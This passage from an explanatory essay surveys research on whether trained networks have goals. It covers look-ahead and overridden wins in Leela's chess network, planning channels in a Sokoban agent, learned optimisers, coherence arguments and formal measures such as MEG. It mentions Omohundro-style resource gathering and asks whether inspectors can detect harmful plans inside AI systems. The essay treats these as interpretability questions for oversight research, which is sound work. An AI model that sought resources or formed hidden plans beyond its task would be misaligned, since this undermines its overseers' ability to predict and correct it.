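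A reader of the post argued that even "look-ahead" overstates what the network does, and that it may only recognise patterns that span several moves. It could learn that a knight move to g6 tends to be strong when the enemy king is in the corner, its escape square is covered and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training it could learn the exceptions, such as a bishop that can drop back and block the check. On this account, damaging the information about h4 would also spoil the move, because the pattern includes whether a rook can safely get to h4. The information would be in the same place and have the same effect without the network working through a sequence of moves.

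The reader suggested a test to distinguish look-ahead from reliance on patterns. Researchers would train a network both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, but leave one type of checkmate out of the prediction training. The network would still learn to play the moves that lead to that type. If it looked ahead, it could follow those moves to the end and predict the checkmate, whereas a network relying on patterns would have learned no pattern for predicting it.

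Jenner replied that there is no sharp line between specific rules and a general procedure. A rule about a king on h8 could be broadened to cover the mirror image with a king on a8, then any pawn that can't capture because of a pin, and eventually become a fully general procedure. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle and pointed to the attention heads, which work across a wide range of positions.

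The reader is right that patching and probing can't settle this, and Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. For sensitivity to outcomes, the important question is how far the ability extends. As with direct and amortised optimisation, a system that can follow any sequence of moves to its end can respond to an outcome it has never met in training, while one with many long patterns can do so only where those patterns fit. Cruz's finding that one head handles the same sequence at different distances is some evidence of generality, but the sequences are all ordinary chess tactics of a kind probably common in the training games.

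### Winning moves that later layers override

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that the network solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked what happens inside it when it fails. They used a technique called the logit lens, which switches off all the layers after a chosen one and lets the policy head read the activations as they stand. This gives a set of move preferences for every layer. The preferences improve with depth, though not evenly. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose quickly to 993 at layer 5, crept up to 1,117 by layer 11, then jumped to 2,268 at the final output. (The numbering starts at 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.)

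In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in an earlier layer but not in the final output. The table follows one puzzle, where capturing on b1 with the queen forces checkmate, while the quiet pawn move to b5 leaves the player losing.

| Read after | Queen takes on b1 | Pawn to b5 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 11 | 40.5% | 35.8% |
| Layer 12 | 41.8% | 33.6% |
| Layer 13 | 57.0% | 8.9% |
| Final output | 36.0% | 36.1% |

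When given the position that follows each move, the value head puts the player's chance of winning at 99.3% after the queen capture and 0.2% after the pawn move. The network still gives the pawn move a slightly higher probability, so without an external search it would play the losing move.

To collect such cases, Sandmann and colleagues applied filters similar to those of the 2024 study, but kept puzzles in which a layer found the correct first move and the final output did not. They also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played, to ensure that it could continue the line correctly. This left 8,648 puzzles, compared with 23,601 that passed the filters and were solved by the network. In 87.3% of the overridden puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice. Most of the correct moves are checks or captures,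 but the network chose a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. Four other Leela networks also override solutions, but the causal experiments cover only this one.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three earlier experiments on the overridden puzzles to test whether look-ahead breaks down in these positions and an early layer finds the right move by luck. Patching again showed that the third move's landing square matters in the middle layers. Zeroing the single weight in layer 12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The causal effects were somewhat smaller, which makes sense because the correct move's probability was already lower.

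These tests show that look-ahead is present, but not that it was necessary for finding the solution in the earlier layers. To check this, the team took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move ranked first at layer 13. When they cut the one attention link, the correct move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other links instead. Also cutting the matching link in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%. Information may also travel by other routes, so these figures are lower bounds. Look-ahead was therefore necessary for a good share of the solutions, and some of the others may have come from simpler rules.

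### What the value head registers

In 97.0% of the overridden puzzles, the value head gives the player a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. This comparison takes two extra passes, one for each resulting position, and the network makes neither when it chooses a move. In the single pass that produces the move, the value head's output does not reflect the win, so the comparison does not show that the network knows which move is better and plays the other one.

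| Value head's average chance of a win | Solved puzzles | Overridden puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first move | 63.0% | 21.6% |
| After the correct first move | 88.6% | 75.6% |

A player who had calculated a forced win would be as confident before the first move as after it. On the overridden puzzles, the value head's forecast more than triples once that move is played. Even on solved puzzles, it rises by about 26 percentage points. The network's look-ahead is therefore strong enough to rank the right move first in some layer, but it doesn't lead the value head to rate the position as won before the move is played.

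Sandmann and colleagues explain the low forecasts by comparing them with the network's own move preferences. Suppose the network gives 20% probability to a move after which it would win 80% of the time, and 80% to moves after which it would win 8% of the time. A player who followed those preferences would win 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 8% = 22.4% of games. Sandmann and colleagues did this calculation for every overridden puzzle and got an average of 23.0%, very close to the value head's direct forecast of 21.6%. So the forecast is low roughly because the network is likely to miss the win, and it is quite accurate as a prediction of the network's own play.

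### A learned preference for safe play

The training objective does not cause the overrides. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on each overridden puzzle to find out what the policy head would have learned from it. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution. The positions were probably too rare to come up in training, so the network applies heuristics that work in ordinary positions.

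The team suspected a habit of playing safe. To measure it, they used a version of Stockfish that still had hand-written scores for things like king safety and threats. For each layer they calculated

preference for a concept = sum over legal moves of (probability of the move × change in the concept's score).

Suppose one move raises king safety by 20 points and the only other move lowers it by 30. If a layer assigns them probabilities of 40% and 60%, its preference for king safety is 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 30 = −10. If a layer assigns them 70% and 30%, its preference is 14 − 9 = +5, so it favours safety. In the real network, the early and middle layers favoured attacking the enemy king and making threats. The later layers put increasing weight on protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

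The researchers then changed the preference directly. Using positions from ordinary games, they found the direction of change in the activations that makes the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats. During the puzzles, they shifted the activations at layer 13 in the opposite direction, and the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles it had failed. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same shift and failed 129 it had previously solved, which raised its success rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Shifts in random directions helped much less.

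Steering is good evidence that caution contributes to the overrides, but it may do more than recover solutions the network had already found. On the general set, the steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, compared with 62.4% of the overridden ones. Part of the gain must come from making the network more aggressive, which helps because many puzzles are won by a sacrifice. The higher figure for overridden puzzles suggests that steering works better when a layer has already found the solution. Sandmann and colleagues say that they have not worked out how the network implements its preference for caution, and that Stockfish's concepts only approximate what the network represents.

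### A checkmate in one move

The newer network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* can also rate a cautious move above a win that needs hardly any look-ahead. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. The network gives this move 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture that doesn't end the game and 26.1% for another queen move.

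The study traced part of the reason to White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate. When the researchers removed the pawn, the probability of the checkmate rose to 91.7%. They got almost the same result, 90.6%, by leaving the pawn in place and zeroing the feature that detects it. Their explanation is that the pawn makes White's king look well defended, which makes the network less sensitive to a chance to win immediately.

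The network represents why the checkmate works. One of its features marks squares that an enemy rook covers, and the feature is inactive on h7 because Black's rook can't defend that square. When the researchers activated it there, the probability of the checkmate fell from 28.8% to 9.3%, as it should if the rook could recapture. This is a single position, chosen because it is revealing, so it doesn't show how often the network gives a checkmate a probability as low as 28.8%. It does show that the relevant facts can shift the network's choice in the right direction without determining it.

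### A flaw in the goal or in the play?

Control of action requires that a represented objective determine what the system does. In the full Leela engine, the value head's scores largely meet this requirement. When the search tries the neglected move, the value head rates the resulting position highly, and the search then visits that move more often. Sandmann and colleagues found that the engine solves the overridden puzzles if it has enough time to search, although it needs more time than it would with the preferences from layer 13. An override is therefore a fault in the engine's competence, since the policy head initially misdirects the search and the search later corrects the error.

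When the network plays without search, its value head can't affect its move, because no connection runs from the value head to the policy head. Deleting the value head after training wouldn't change the moves the network plays in a single pass. The forecast of a win, which is the most obvious candidate for a represented goal, therefore plays no part in choosing the move.

The network might still represent winning somewhere in the layers that both heads share, though Jenner didn't expect to find an explicit objective there. In the discussion of the post, Jenner was asked how useful such methods might be for detecting an AI system's plans. Jenner gave the example of finding out whether Leela is really "trying" to win or is pursuing something else that usually accompanies winning, and said that the results so far would not have settled this. The experiments found representations of future moves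 inside the network, but did not find any representation of what makes one future better than another.

We could compare the network to a nervous human player who calculates a queen sacrifice correctly, distrusts it and makes a safe move instead. We would say that the player lacked courage or confidence, not that they didn't want to win. Caution is usually a good way to win, so wanting to win can itself make a player too cautious. The network's overrides are compatible with a goal in the same way, since a system doesn't need to play perfectly to have one.

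But we have other evidence that the nervous player wants to win, since they would play the sacrifice if a friend confirmed that it worked. The engine responds to its search in much the same way. The network alone can't use such a confirmation. Someone could show it the position after the queen capture and get a forecast of 99.3%, then show it the original position again, and it would still slightly prefer the pawn move. The overrides remove one reason for thinking the network has a goal, because finding a winning line inside it no longer shows that the line will decide its move. They don't prove that it has no goal, since any goal can coexist with mistakes. But a single pass looks more like a weighing of learned tendencies, with look-ahead and caution both influencing the move.

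An inspector who finds a harmful plan represented inside a more dangerous system therefore can't conclude that the system will carry it out, and harmless behaviour doesn't show that the system is unable to form such a plan. Sandmann and colleagues note more generally that a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean a system lacks the ability to find the right one. In Leela's case, one intervention at a single layer turned most of the failures into wins.

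## Planning and a learned score inside a box-pushing network

Researchers have come closer to finding a score that ranks plans in a much smaller network than Leela's, one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. One team concludes that this network is a learned optimiser with its own value function.

### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player moves around a walled grid and has to push every box onto a target square. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that the general game is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Sokoban is still a standard test of planning, and *SokoBench* (2026) uses it to test language models.

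In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 900,000 levels of a box-pushing game, each with four boxes, four targets and a playing area of 8×8 squares. The network controls an agent, the figure that pushes the boxes. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. The researchers used model-free training and built neither the game's rules nor a search procedure into the network.

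The network is recurrent, meaning it carries activity from one step to the next, whereas Leela's network starts afresh with each position. It has three layers and runs them three times before every move. Each layer has 32 channels, each of which is a grid with one number for each square of the board. Small tables of weights, called kernels, update the number on a square using the numbers on the squares around it. The network has about 1.3 million weights, compared with Leela's 100 million.

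After training, the network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. Three other networks, which had parts of a planning algorithm built in, solved between 56% and 84%.

### Extra time to think

Guez and colleagues defined planning by a network's behaviour, regardless of its internal workings. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from limited data and benefit from extra time. To test whether extra time helped, they made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running. The network then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty.

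Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network with a larger penalty of 0.1 per move and found that the extra time mostly prevents mistakes caused by acting too soon. In levels that the network could solve only with six extra steps of computation, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early without them.

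The agent also often walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although it loses points for every step. Forcing it to stand still for six steps removed about 75% of these early circles. The team then trained versions that could choose to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, and standing still replaced much of the circling. This suggests that the agent circles because training rewarded the extra computing time.

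Improving with extra time doesn't prove that a network plans, just as improving with extra layers didn't prove it for the chess networks. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, ran a more specific test. They put a box next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor, so the agent can't finish the level. The network solved at least half the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was fourteen squares long. We would expect this if a plan spreads back from the far end a few squares at a time. But a pattern recogniser might also need more passes to take in a longer corridor, so the researchers also had to look inside the network.

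### Three conditions for planning

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. They don't require the agent to have an explicit model of its surroundings like MuZero's, as long as it predicts the consequences somehow.

They looked for plans by training two probes for each square of the board. One predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". Each probe was given only the network's activity at that square, yet it did far better than a similar probe given the board itself. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Probes for the agent's move a given number of steps ahead did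 only slightly better than the same probes given the board. The network therefore seems to store its plan as directions tied to squares rather than as a list of moves. The plan also seems to reach far ahead, since a similar probe in the study by Taufeeque and colleagues predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance.

Changes in the arrows are the evidence that the network evaluates its plans. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box, then switched to a longer route. In another, they first sent two boxes to the same target, then redirected one. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route after the level had begun, the network found a way round in all five of their examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network took it in three examples and kept to the longer route in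 two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching.

This is the weakest part of their case, because it rests on a few levels that they designed themselves. Most of the changes also show only that the network drops a route that won't work. Choosing the better of two workable routes requires a comparison, and the network was unreliable at this when a shortcut opened up.

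Stronger evidence that plans guide the agent comes from an experiment by Bush and colleagues. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They then changed the network's activity to mark the short route as "never" and to point the first arrow along the long route. When they did this in the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of the first set and 80.6% of the second. After random changes of similar size, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1%. The rest of the planned route changed too, which suggests that the network built a new plan around the altered arrow.

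### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later explained much of how the network makes these plans. They inspected all 96 channels and could read the plan directly from 59, which they call path channels. For example, a high number on a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later moves. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

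The network builds a route from both ends. Some kernels respond to the picture of the board and put high numbers next to boxes and targets. Others then extend the route one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. The kernels that continue straight are stronger than those that turn a corner, so a route usually runs straight until something blocks it. These kernels encode which square each move leads to, so they amount to part of a model of the game's rules, even though the training was model-free.

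Walls put negative numbers into the path channels, and these numbers stop routes from running through walls. The kernels that extend routes also carry the negative numbers back along a dead end, erasing the route there. In one large level, a route grew back from the target, took the wrong branch at a fork and hit a wall. Negative numbers then spread back towards the fork, and a route grew along the other branch and joined the one coming from the box. When the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the planned route went through the wall.

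Two routes may also lead away from the same box. The channels for different directions then suppress each other until one is left. Suppose that "down" starts at 0.60 on the box's square and "right" at 0.50, and that in each round a direction gains half its own value and loses half its rival's. (The numbers and the rule are simplified.)

| Round | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.50 |
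| 1 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

The lead doubles every round, and in the fourth round "right" falls below zero. In the real network, a slight lead also grew until one route had eliminated the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels hold the plan by erasing what those channels carried over from one step to the next, so that the network had to recompute it from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels this way reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain this difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still caused a 41.3% drop.

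They also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action than it was about to take. Editing the box-movement channels worked 86.3% of the time. Editing the agent-movement channels worked only 53.2% of the time, at least partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

The team found the same basic mechanism in four other networks they trained from different random starting weights. The mechanism also explains why the original network could solve zigzag mazes of up to 15×15 squares but failed on larger ones, where the numbers faded before the two ends of a route could meet. Multiplying the weights of the kernels that maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve mazes of up to 25×25. The researchers still can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why small and apparently irrelevant changes to a level sometimes change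 its plan.

### Is this a learned optimiser?

Hubinger and colleagues defined learned optimisers in 2019 as models that search using an explicit objective, but they had no clear example. Taufeeque and colleagues say the Sokoban network shows that agentic learned optimisers exist. They contrast it with language models that fit a line to points, which may optimise something but don't act on an environment.

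They argue that the numbers in the path channels work like the *Q* scores in Q-learning. Targets supply positive numbers and walls supply negative ones. Both spread along possible routes, and the network usually picks the direction with the highest number. The team's conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, more cautiously call this "sort of a value function".

Unlike a true *Q* score, the numbers leave out the penalty for each step. With a penalty of 0.1, a route of 13 steps should score 0.6 less than a route of 7, but the network doesn't lower a route's number for its length. It normally chooses the shorter route because that one connects first and then suppresses the other. If a route grows by one square from each end per round, a gap of 7 squares closes in four rounds and a gap of 13 in seven.

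The researchers tested this by setting the network's starting activity so that a 13-step route and a 7-step route were both already drawn to within two squares of the target. The network chose the longer route. When they left three squares undrawn on the longer route and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter one.

They call this departure from the training reward benign, and it probably makes little difference in ordinary levels. But it matters to anyone who hopes to find out what a system wants by reading its internal score. Someone who watched the network play would say that it prefers short routes, but someone who read only the numbers in the path channels would not find that preference, because it comes from how the routes grow rather than from the score.

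There is a good case that the network represents an objective, because an engineer can find numbers in it that favour some routes over others, and change the route by changing those numbers. This isn't true of a bottle cap or a table of stored answers. The network also applies the same procedure to boards it has never seen, including boards with more boxes. Guez and colleagues found that its success rate fell by only 3.5% when they gave it seven boxes instead of four.

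One reason for doubt is that the Sokoban network represents its plan and its score with the same numbers. A high number on a square both marks the planned route and makes the network more likely to choose that route. In AlphaZero, by contrast, an engineer can replace the value head without changing the search. The Sokoban network's nearest equivalent to a separate objective is the set of kernels that start routes at target squares. If an engineer made those kernels respond to some other kind of square, the network would presumably plan to push boxes there.

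It is also unclear whether the network searches. In their earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do this. They had found no sign of rival plans existing at the same time, and a probe for the value of each plan had failed. The later study found rival plans, but no value for a whole plan. The network selects between directions on a single square, and a built-in bias towards some directions can decide the outcome when two routes are equally good.

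These scores also concern the route of only one box, whereas solving a level means getting all four boxes onto targets. The network has to match boxes to targets and move them in an order that doesn't block the rest. The redirected boxes in Bush and colleagues' examples suggest that it does some of this, but none of the studies found a number that represents a solved level. The network does have a value head that predicts its total reward, but as in Leela's network, that output is used in training and not to choose moves.

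The claim therefore seems right about how the network chooses routes, but unproven for the game as a whole. The network builds alternative routes, scores them and follows the one with the highest score, which is a modest form of optimisation. We can fairly say that it represents the objective of connecting a box to a target. It may also represent the objective of solving the level elsewhere, or solving the level may just be the usual result of connecting one box after another.

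### The five requirements

The Sokoban network meets the control-of-action requirement better than Leela's network does without search. In Leela's network, later layers can override a winning line, whereas the Sokoban network mostly does what its path channels indicate. It also tends to resist bad instructions. In their earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues could often redirect a box, but not into a position that would obviously have made the level unsolvable. When they stopped interfering with a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

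The network is sensitive to outcomes within the game it learned. It reroutes around new walls and handles extra boxes, though it may miss a new shortcut. But it has no input for specifying a new goal. If the rules now rewarded keeping boxes off the targets, it would still push them onto the targets, like the tic-tac-toe table after the rule is reversed.

The network represents nothing about the world beyond the board. Bush and colleagues showed it levels with no agent, so none of its actions could move a box. It still planned routes from boxes to targets, although in some levels the plan later disappeared. The routes therefore seem to depend on where the boxes and targets are, and not to represent whether an agent is there to push the boxes.

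The network's choice of means is also limited, since it can only move the agent in four directions. When the agent circles, it uses ordinary moves to gain computing time. This looks like a small version of the resource-gathering that Omohundro predicted, but his robot works out that resources would help. The Sokoban network had played a huge number of levels in which hasty pushes lost points and circling avoided them, so training could have produced the habit directly. Nothing suggests that the network would seek computing time in ways that training had never rewarded.

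The network's plans persist for one level at most. It carries them from step to step and plays much worse without them, so the same routes guide the agent over dozens of moves. If the agent makes the level unsolvable, it walks in circles until time runs out. Researchers have found no plans in the network for later levels, and switching it off between levels would not affect anything it is known to score.

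## Formal measures of goal-directedness

The studies of Leela and the Sokoban network judged each system by examining its internals. Other researchers have tried to define goal-directedness mathematically, so that anyone could calculate from a system's behaviour how strongly it pursues a given goal. The main difficulty is that any behaviour perfectly fits some utility function, so finding one that fits doesn't show that the system is pursuing a goal.

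### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah set out the problem in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, which criticises an argument that, like Omohundro's, relies on coherence theorems about agents with consistent preferences. According to that argument, we shouldn't expect to catch a system much smarter than us being inconsistent, so we should expect it to act as if it maximised expected utility. It then seems easy to conclude that the system would behave like Omohundro's robot.

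Shah blocks that step by constructing a utility function that fits any system, much like the objective that fits the bottle cap. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* an action, and define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system would in fact do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The system scores 1, the maximum, at every step, so it maximises *U*. The same argument applies to a robot that only twitches or one that follows a long list of random actions. It also applies to Omohundro's traveller who goes round in circles, because a utility function over whole itineraries can rank the circular one highest.

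So the fact that a system maximises something doesn't show that it has a goal. Shah makes an exception for systems that contain an explicit utility function and maximise its expected value. Such a function has to be fairly simple, and he expects simple ones to usually produce goal-directed behaviour. Shannon's scoring rule is a simple, explicit function of this kind, although it covers only board positions.

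*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as sound but holds that it misses a connection between coherence and goals. The connection may be simplicity. A utility function that reproduces a random list of actions is as long as the list, whereas "win the game" is short and covers millions of moves. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence pushes systems towards having goals even if it doesn't prove that they have them. Training can supply such a push, since a system rewarded for results will stop going round in circles. That is probably right, but then the evidence for a goal comes from the system's training, and Shah's point about the theorems stands.

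### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. For a given utility function, the paper measures how much better we can predict the system's choices if we assume that it pursues that function than if we guess at random.

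This requires a model of what pursuing a utility function looks like, and the model must allow for mistakes. For each average utility that a system could achieve, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, which assumes nothing about the system beyond its level of success. For a single choice, this gives

probability of an action = exp(*β* × its expected utility) ÷ the sum of the same quantity over all actions.

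The number *β* stands for how reliably the system picks good actions. At 0 it picks at random, at infinity it always picks the best action, and below 0 it favours bad ones. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is then

MEG(*π*) = max over *π*\* of E [ sum over decisions of ( log *π*\*(choice | what the system observes) − log(1 ÷ number of options) ) ].

Here *π* is the system's actual behaviour, *π*\* ranges over the model behaviours, and E is the average over the situations and choices that *π* produces. The logarithms are natural.

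In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. Getting the cheese is worth +1, and missing it is worth −1.

| How often the mouse goes the right way | Best *β* | Average log probability under the model | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.55 | −0.56 | 0.13 |
| 100% | infinite | 0 | 0.69 |

For the mouse that is right 75% of the time, the best model also predicts the right way with probability 0.75. Its average log probability is 0.75 × log 0.75 + 0.25 × log 0.25 = −0.56. Random guessing gets log ½ = −0.69, so assuming that the mouse wants cheese improves the prediction by 0.13.

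A mouse that goes the wrong way 75% of the time also scores 0.13, because consistently missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than consistently finding it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative in such cases, but they leave this out for simplicity.

Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because the best *β* halves. A system always scores 0 towards anything its actions can't affect. The highest possible score is the sum, over all decisions, of the natural logarithm of the number of options. That is 0.69 for one choice between two actions, 6.9 for ten such choices, and 3.4 for one chess move with 30 legal alternatives. MEG therefore measures how much evidence we have that a system isn't acting at random. Longer tasks provide more opportunities for such evidence, so a higher score on a longer task doesn't mean that the system wants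 something more.

### Choosing what the goal could be about

When the utility function is unknown, one can take the highest MEG score over a class of utility functions. If that class included functions of the system's own actions, every deterministic system would get the maximum score by Shah's construction, and the measure would be meaningless. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use only utility functions of other variables, such as where the cheese ends up. For the same reason, they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

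"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tested MEG in a small grid world with a goal square, a cliff and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards the cliff. Policies with more random moves scored lower, as they should. But a policy that was optimal apart from a 10% chance of random moves scored only 2.4 with respect to the reward it was built to maximise, and 26.1 with respect to another utility function that the algorithm found. This is presumably because costly mistakes are rare under the model, whereas this policy was as likely to make a costly random move as a harmless one. The utility function that best predicts a system's behaviour can therefore differ from the one it was built to maximise.

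Another test widened the goal from one square to three. The best policy's score towards the true reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of goal-directedness. Its score over all utility functions hardly changed, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if only those were rewarded.

One theorem about MEG bears on whether an engine's goal is about the real world. If a system's actions can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, its highest MEG score over utility functions of the nearer outcome is at least as high as its highest score over utility functions of the distant one. A chess program's moves affect who gets the prize money only through the positions on the board. Its highest score for the prize therefore can't exceed its highest score for board positions, so MEG can't show from play alone that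 the program's goal is about the real world.

MEG also does not separate how much a system wants a goal from how able it is to achieve it. A beginner who tries hard to win but plays badly gets a low score. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes a remedy from Tom Everitt and colleagues. They first estimate a system's abilities in controlled tests, then compare its behaviour on the task with the best those abilities allow.

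### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of the same behaviour. A device reacts to its inputs by some rule, while an agent acts to maximise some utility function. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [ P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device) ].

"Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency" compares two models of a triangle moving around a grid with four balloons. In the device model, the triangle responds only to its last move and whatever is in front of it. In the agent model, it tries to reach one of the balloons but sometimes makes mistakes.

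| Behaviour | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | more than 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | about 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | Agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | about 12 to 1 |

The detour is stronger evidence of agency than the direct route, because the balloon it led to was hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to get there.

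Whether a system is classified as an agent or a device depends on which agents the observer considers. On one path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent explanation was far more probable if agents could change goals, but the device explanation was more probable if they couldn't. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the result a subjective probability, which reflects the observer's background knowledge.

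They also discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that preceded AlphaZero. The network plays Go well even without tree search. Describing it as a device would mostly mean listing a huge number of weights, while the description "It wants to win at the game of go" is much shorter. Their approach therefore favours calling the network an agent, even though it only reacts to the current position.

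### If actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In an online essay, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues illustrate the idea with Mr Jones, who waters his lawn because it makes the grass green. If someone replaced the grass with a type that needs less water, he would water it less, but a sprinkler on a timer would keep running as before.

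The method represents this in a diagram with two kinds of variable. Ordinary variables represent what happens, such as whether the sprinkler is on and how green the grass is. Mechanism variables represent how those things come about, such as Mr Jones's watering policy and how the grass responds to water. If changing how the grass responds would change the watering policy, Mr Jones may be an agent with a goal concerning the grass. He can't adapt to a change that comes after his policy is fixed, such as someone painting the grass brown overnight.

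Unlike MEG, this causal definition depends on what would happen if something changed. MEG describes behaviour only in the situations a system actually meets, so two almost identical systems can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations. But MacDermott and colleagues object that the causal method depends on which variables someone has labelled as mechanisms. A diagram of the mouse and its cheese can include mechanism variables or omit them, and the method finds an agent only if they are included. It also gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas goal-directedness seems to come in degrees.

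In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo ask whether we can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a world it can't fully observe. They look only at the finished machine, and contrast this with a method that takes into account how a system came to exist. Even a machine with no outputs can meet their criterion, with "actions" that exist only in the interpretation, but its MEG would be 0.

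### Separating goals from beliefs

A system that fails after a change might have no goal, or it might have a goal and a mistaken belief about the change. Levine distinguishes these cases by describing an agent with a world-model, which gives the probability of each observation and each result of an action, and a separate utility function over whole courses of events. The goal distributions of active inference are easy to convert into utility functions by taking the logarithm of each desired probability. For example, desired probabilities of 0.9 for winning and 0.1 for losing give utilities of −0.11 and −2.30. The remaining difference is that an active inference agent also values information for its own sake.

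Levine tests a thermostat by connecting it to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder. A system that kept succeeding after many such rewirings would need a model of what its actions do. A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt makes this precise in a simple setting with one decision. If we know an agent's utility function, and the agent does nearly as well as possible under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, then we can infer from its choices an approximately correct causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its utility. The theorem doesn't establish whether the agent represents that model internally.

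Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments. Treatment A works only in patients with a certain hidden factor, while treatment B cures 30% of all patients. An experimenter varies the share of patients with the factor and tells the agent that share. If the agent switches to A when the share passes 50%, it acts as if A cures 60% of patients with the factor, since half of 60% is 30%. But it would switch at the same point if it believed that A cures 80% of those patients and, because of side effects, valued a cure by A three quarters as much as a cure by B. The experimenter therefore can't infer the agent's beliefs from the switching point without knowing its values.

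### A minimax player and a table with the same moves

We apply these measures to the minimax player and the stored table from the tic-tac-toe example. In that position, X has five possible moves, one of which wins by completing the top row. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and we assume good play afterwards. The table below gives each player's MEG towards winning, with a minus sign where the player does worse than random.

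| Situation | Minimax player | Stored table |
|---|---|---|
| Usual game | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Two squares swapped: naming one marks the other | 1.61 | −0.51 |
| Three in a row loses | 0.51 | −0.92 |

The minimax player receives each change as an input, while the stored table does not change. In the usual game, both players choose the only winning move out of five, so both score log 5 = 1.61. More games under the usual rules would not distinguish the players, because they always make the same moves. Orseau and colleagues' test can't distinguish them here either.

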